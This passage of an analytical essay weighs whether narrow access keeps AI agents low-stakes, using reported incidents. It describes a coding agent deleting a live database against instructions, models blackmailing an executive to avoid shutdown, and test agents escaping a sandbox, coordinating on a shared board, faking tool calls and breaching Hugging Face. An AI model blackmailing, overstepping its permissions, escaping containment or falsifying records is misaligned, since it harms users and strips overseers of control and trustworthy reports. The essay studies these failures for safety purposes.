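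As with BoMAI's cancer drug, the harm from an error depends on how people use the answer, and the description of the datacentre doesn't cover that. A wrong answer about storing information might slow a program down for a week, but a paper that wrongly concludes that the company's next AI is safe might lead the company to release a dangerous system.

Three of the sketch's four authors took up this problem a year later in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess whether the next is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. It argues that the plan could fail catastrophically even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. In most fields, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here an overly optimistic assessment could lead people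 to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

They expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to find than errors in research done by humans. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, an agent writing a test for whether a model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model.

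Correlation is a problem here too, because agents share weights and training data and often rely on the same assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the AI is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on one shared assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, the chance is still 33%. A company that mistook such papers for independent evidence could badly underestimate the risk, even if every paper was accurate by its own standards.

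This is an important weakness in the 2025 sketch. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods for supervising advanced AI, including debate, don't have a satisfactory way to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another. Debate divides a claim into the steps of a logical argument, but judging whether an AI is safe involves weighing many partial, overlapping pieces of evidence. Debate might therefore catch the false statements in each paper but miss a mistake in how the papers' findings are combined.

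### Where the claim stops working

Buhl and colleagues concede that their low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They think the argument is still useful because early, carefully confined systems might do alignment research that makes later ones safer. This requires a period in which AI can do this research but would still have to take many bad actions to cause a disaster. That period may be short or nonexistent. UK AISI warns on its Alignment Project website that systems capable of automated alignment research may already be capable of catastrophic harm.

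They also suggest ways to extend the argument to high-stakes settings. The agent could propose many candidate actions, and debates could evaluate them before it carries any out. Bad actions could then be caught before they cause harm, but this wouldn't fully repair the fourth claim, because even one that got through could be too many. They also think it's plausible that people make fewer mistakes when the consequences are more severe, in which case the remaining errors would mostly be minor. That might be true of accidents, but an agent trying to do harm would look for the severe mistakes that people still make.

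The research agenda of May 2025 also suggests averaging over many outputs so that nobody acts on a single one. In the simplest version, the company asks three copies of the agent and accepts an answer only if at least two agree. If each copy independently gives the same wrong answer one time in a thousand, two or more will do so only about three times in a million. But if the copies always make the same mistakes, the company will still accept the wrong answer one time in a thousand.

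## What incidents and tests of 2025 and 2026 show

Buhl and colleagues imagined an agent in an offline datacentre. A year later, OpenAI explained how real agents had got out of a test environment that it had tried to close. This and other incidents and experiments bear on whether capability or access affects the stakes more. The table sorts them by both. "Weaker" means the models of 2025, and "stronger" means those of mid-2026 or later.

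| | Narrow access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | Simulated office assistants with an email account blackmailed an executive (2025) | A coding agent deleted a company's live database (2025) |
| Stronger agent | Agents in a test without internet access broke into another company (July 2026); tests of unreleased models exposed weaknesses in internet cryptography (December 2026) | Attackers with AI tools could reach millions of vulnerable web servers, but investigators confirmed only a handful of break-ins (October and November 2026) |

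Something serious happened even in the left-hand column, so access alone doesn't set the stakes. Capability alone doesn't either, since the top row doesn't look much safer than the bottom one. But these cases can't settle the dispute, because they differ in many other ways and people mostly hear about an agent when something has gone wrong. The bottom-right case also involves people using AI tools, not agents acting on their own.

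### A weak agent with permission to delete

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to stop making changes, but by his account it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. He said the agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and was able to.

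Deleting a database takes one command, so the agent didn't need to be very capable to do it. A far more capable agent couldn't have done more harm to that database, because this one deleted all of it. The backup limited the loss. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, which protects live data from mistakes by both weak and strong agents.

This is one user's account, so it doesn't show how often such agents delete things. It does show that an agent with broad access can cause a serious loss without being very capable. Critics can accept this, because they claim that capability adds dangers, not that a weak agent is safe with any permission.

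### Blackmail from an inbox

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of only an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

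The researchers designed the story so that blackmail was an obvious way to avoid replacement, and they knew of no real agent that had done this. The models may also have noticed that the story was artificial. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. These rates are therefore weak evidence of what happens in real offices.

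For judging stakes, it matters more that models of 2025 could find the option at all than how high the rates were. Their emails reached the person who decided whether to keep them running, which is the kind of output channel that worried Chalmers, even though they couldn't run code or move money in this scenario. Anthropic recommended limiting the information that agents see and having people approve irreversible actions. Either precaution could have removed the threat without changing the model.

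### How agents left a closed test

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In this benchmark, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

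Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flag without doing the task. But they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never ran the check they were trying to evade, so these efforts didn't improve their scores.

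Several barriers failed or were missing:

- *The network.* Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal package store, and the store could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used it to send requests of their own.
- *Separation between agents.* All the agents shared the store. They could leave messages there with only the minimal permissions needed to install a package.
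- *Monitoring.* OpenAI had automatic monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations.
- *Product safeguards.* OpenAI had also left out the instructions, reviews and filters that restrain the models its customers use.
- *Escalation.* One team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't realise what those messages meant. Staff rebuilt the package store, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new board.
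- *Hugging Face's own defences.* The agents found login credentials that users had exposed publicly, then exploited unknown flaws in the company's systems.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This is close to the typical catastrophe Shlegeris describes, in which an AI takes control of the computers it runs on. That day, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations. The harm was limited, but 68 days had passed since the first message in the package store.

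OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Agents also probed their surroundings more often for ways to cheat, and training reinforced this. Christiano's definition of low stakes relies on training to correct mistakes before they add up to something serious. In this run, the training signal rewarded the mistakes instead, as it did when Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls.

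Some agents also falsified the record that people would need to correct them. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, the agent faked tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people, but the same technique could mislead a human investigator.

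OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve how well the system detects this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Even if that had reduced the number of attackers from 700 to seven, those seven might still have been enough for the breach, because a single agent found the working credentials and shared them with all the others.

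METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and didn't assess its safeguards, so the account of which barriers failed comes largely from OpenAI. Most transcripts were extremely long, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them about the behaviour of its own copies.

### Would weaker agents have stayed inside?

Neither METR nor OpenAI reports testing a much weaker model in the same environment, so the best available evidence is how much skill each step required. Leaving a note in the package store took little skill. The first note, on 12 May, asked other agents for a missing file. Reaching Hugging Face's servers from there required finding and combining several unknown flaws, which is expert work. A much weaker agent would probably have left notes but stayed inside the environment.

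This is good evidence for the critics' first premise, that a more capable agent has more options. The agents' official permissions didn't include the internet, but they could reach it because they were able to find flaws.

The number of agents and their ability to communicate also matter. If each of 10,000 independent agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and with a message board the rest can follow. If each agent were a hundred times less likely to find a way out, the chance that at least one did would still be about 10%. METR judged that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

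The agents also tended to fail together, which Christiano had worried could happen even with systems that were each harmless alone. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. OpenAI quotes a few that refused. Another hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO".

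Persistence may have mattered as much as skill. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the agents that drove the incident used an enormous amount of reasoning effort. METR didn't report how many copies of each model OpenAI launched, so the internal model's 95% share of the attackers doesn't show that it was more likely to attack.

Tighter limits on access could have stopped even these agents. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* quotes Andrew Chipman, a security specialist at ProCircular, who thought the environment should have been physically separate from the internet. If OpenAI had loaded the software packages beforehand and connected the machines to nothing else, the agents would have had no package store to escape through. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI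 Model* argues that the attacker used familiar techniques and was new only in its speed and autonomy. It recommends old precautions, such as isolating whatever runs code.

So Narayanan and Kapoor have a point about ordinary security engineering, but OpenAI thought it had done that engineering. Its technical report on the incident still describes the evaluations as taking place in "a secure environment". Developers have to judge whether a setting is low-stakes from the access they believe an agent has, and the agent may be better than they are at finding out what access it really has.

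The incident is also an example of a risk raised in the 2025 safety case sketch, that separate runs might build on one another. The board preserved what earlier agents had learned, so stopping an agent didn't remove its contribution. However, OpenAI's sandboxes were less isolated than the datacentre in the sketch, which has no outside connection.

### Old weaknesses that new models can find

An agent can look for mathematical weaknesses in a published algorithm without the access it would need to break into a server. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, in the statement's words, "have always existed".

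This is a real example of the difference between the two readings of ρ. A text describing the attack was always among the possible outputs of any chatbot, and even of the random typist, so the literal ρ didn't change. The practical ρ rose when somebody could actually produce that text, and this didn't require giving the model a new tool or permission.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports earlier, less serious results. Researchers using Claude Mythos Preview greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

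The weaknesses announced in December concern cryptography in use, but the companies say the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat". Both descriptions could be right, because the danger depends on who else learns of the weaknesses and how soon. An attacker would need to know the method and have something to use it on, such as intercepted messages. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

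They are also moving their own systems to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses, and plan to finish in the first half of 2027. If the weaknesses affect message encryption, the move will protect future messages, but neither it nor retraining the model would protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was already replacing its older cryptography. He made an exception in case AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptography relies on. HAWK is a small reason for caution, since it was designed to replace older cryptography.

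The companies haven't named the algorithms or said how much of the work the models did, so outsiders can't tell how far the stakes have risen or how long secrecy will help. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend the research. According to the joint statement, slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, restricting what one company's model can access gives defenders some time but doesn't remove the danger.

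### Why the PHP flaws did less harm than people feared

Defenders had much less time in October 2026, after a leak revealed details of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, researchers at the security company Calif had found the flaws in August using an AI model, though a human decided where to look. The flaws could let an attacker read a server's memory or, in some setups, take control of the server. The leak came two days before a fix was due, so PHP's developers released the fix early, on 21 October.

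*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported the next day that attackers had already made millions of attempts. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen none succeed. Some later did, and on 28 October *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. Another series of attacks began on 30 October, some using destructive tools, according to *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). But about three weeks after the fix, ITPro found only a handful of confirmed break-ins and no sign of mass exploitation, though earlier break-ins may yet come to light.

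Most of the evidence is against crediting the emergency fix. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) cites figures from Censys, which counted over 50 million exposed servers and found that more than half were still unpatched in mid-November. If an attack had worked on one in 10,000 of those 25 million unpatched servers, attackers could have taken control of 2,500 servers.

Security specialists interviewed by ITPro give a better explanation. A working attack needs details of how the target server's copy of PHP arranges its memory, which are hard to learn remotely without crashing the program. Servers differ, so an attack that works in a laboratory often fails elsewhere. Many of the attack programs in circulation also came from people who used AI to write them and lacked the expertise to make them work.

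The stakes therefore stayed lower than one would expect from the number of vulnerable servers, partly because of a barrier that nobody had built for that purpose. This supports the view that the environment matters a great deal. But a more capable future attacker might get past the same barrier, even if the servers stayed the same.

Defenders patched quickly where somebody took responsibility for the fix. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked the PHP versions that websites reported. On selected networks where a hosting company installs updates for its customers, 96% of sites showed a fixed version within two days. On cloud servers that owners have to update themselves, 13% did, rising to only 23% after two weeks. These are minimum figures, because some fixes don't change the version number. But both groups had the same flaw, so the gap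 is good evidence that defences depend on how people organise them as well as on whether a fix exists.

Defenders also have more and more flaws to fix. IPinfo reports that the US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 new ones a month in October and November, about four times the 2025 average. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A lack of money and staff is part of the problem. The foundation responsible for PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

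Owners can also lower the stakes by removing access. After attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets in October, the number of one brand's control panels that anyone could reach over the internet fell from 1,324 to 131. Owners mostly disconnected the panels instead of updating them. This is effective against internet attackers of any ability, but the owners did it only after an attack. Waiting for an attack is tolerable when the first one spoils some food, but much less so when the first one might leave no chance to respond.

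### Why a longer time horizon doesn't mean higher stakes

A model's time horizon is one measure of how quickly attackers' tools are improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 results showed it doubling about every 3.6 months and reaching up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

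The time horizon measures an agent's capability on a particular kind of work, mostly software, rather than the harm it could do. A person could delete Lemkin's database in seconds, so even an agent with a very short time horizon can be dangerous if it has the right permission, while one with a horizon of 27 hours is harmless if it can only choose one of three labels. A 50% success rate also doesn't measure failures that happen once in 100,000 decisions, and testing one agent alone doesn't show what 1,200 agents can do with a shared message board.

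A test's result can also depend heavily on whether cheating counts as success. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, though the higher estimate is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable. An employer who wants honest work should prefer the lower figure, but somebody designing a sandbox should take the higher one seriously despite its imprecision, because an agent that breaks rules to get a result may also break out of the sandbox to get it.

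Nobody has shown that doubling the time horizon doubles an agent's strength against a bank or a power station, so the newer growth rate may not apply to the earlier race between an agent and its defenders. If it did, the agent's strength would double every 3.6 months instead of every 4, and it would catch up after 27 months instead of 36. The trend is better evidence that safety tests go out of date quickly. A barrier that held against last year's model needs testing again, even if the access it allows hasn't changed.

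### Keeping a model inside the company

Developers already treat limited access as a reason to think a dangerous capability is manageable. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It still planned to release the model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This is a sensible precaution against criminals who would ask the model for help, but it doesn't address what the model itself might do for a trusted user or in the company's own tests.

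Even withholding a model from release does not always prevent an attack. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Keeping it internal may even have made the incident more likely, because OpenAI applied fewer safeguards to its own evaluations than to its products.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reports similar worries inside the two companies, citing more than two dozen sources. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The sources said that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources gave no rates and described no experiments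 that outsiders could check, so their accounts are much weaker evidence than the transcripts METR examined.

Developers also have to protect their internal models from theft. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen its security. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. A state that stole a model could give it any access it chose and run it without the developer's monitoring.
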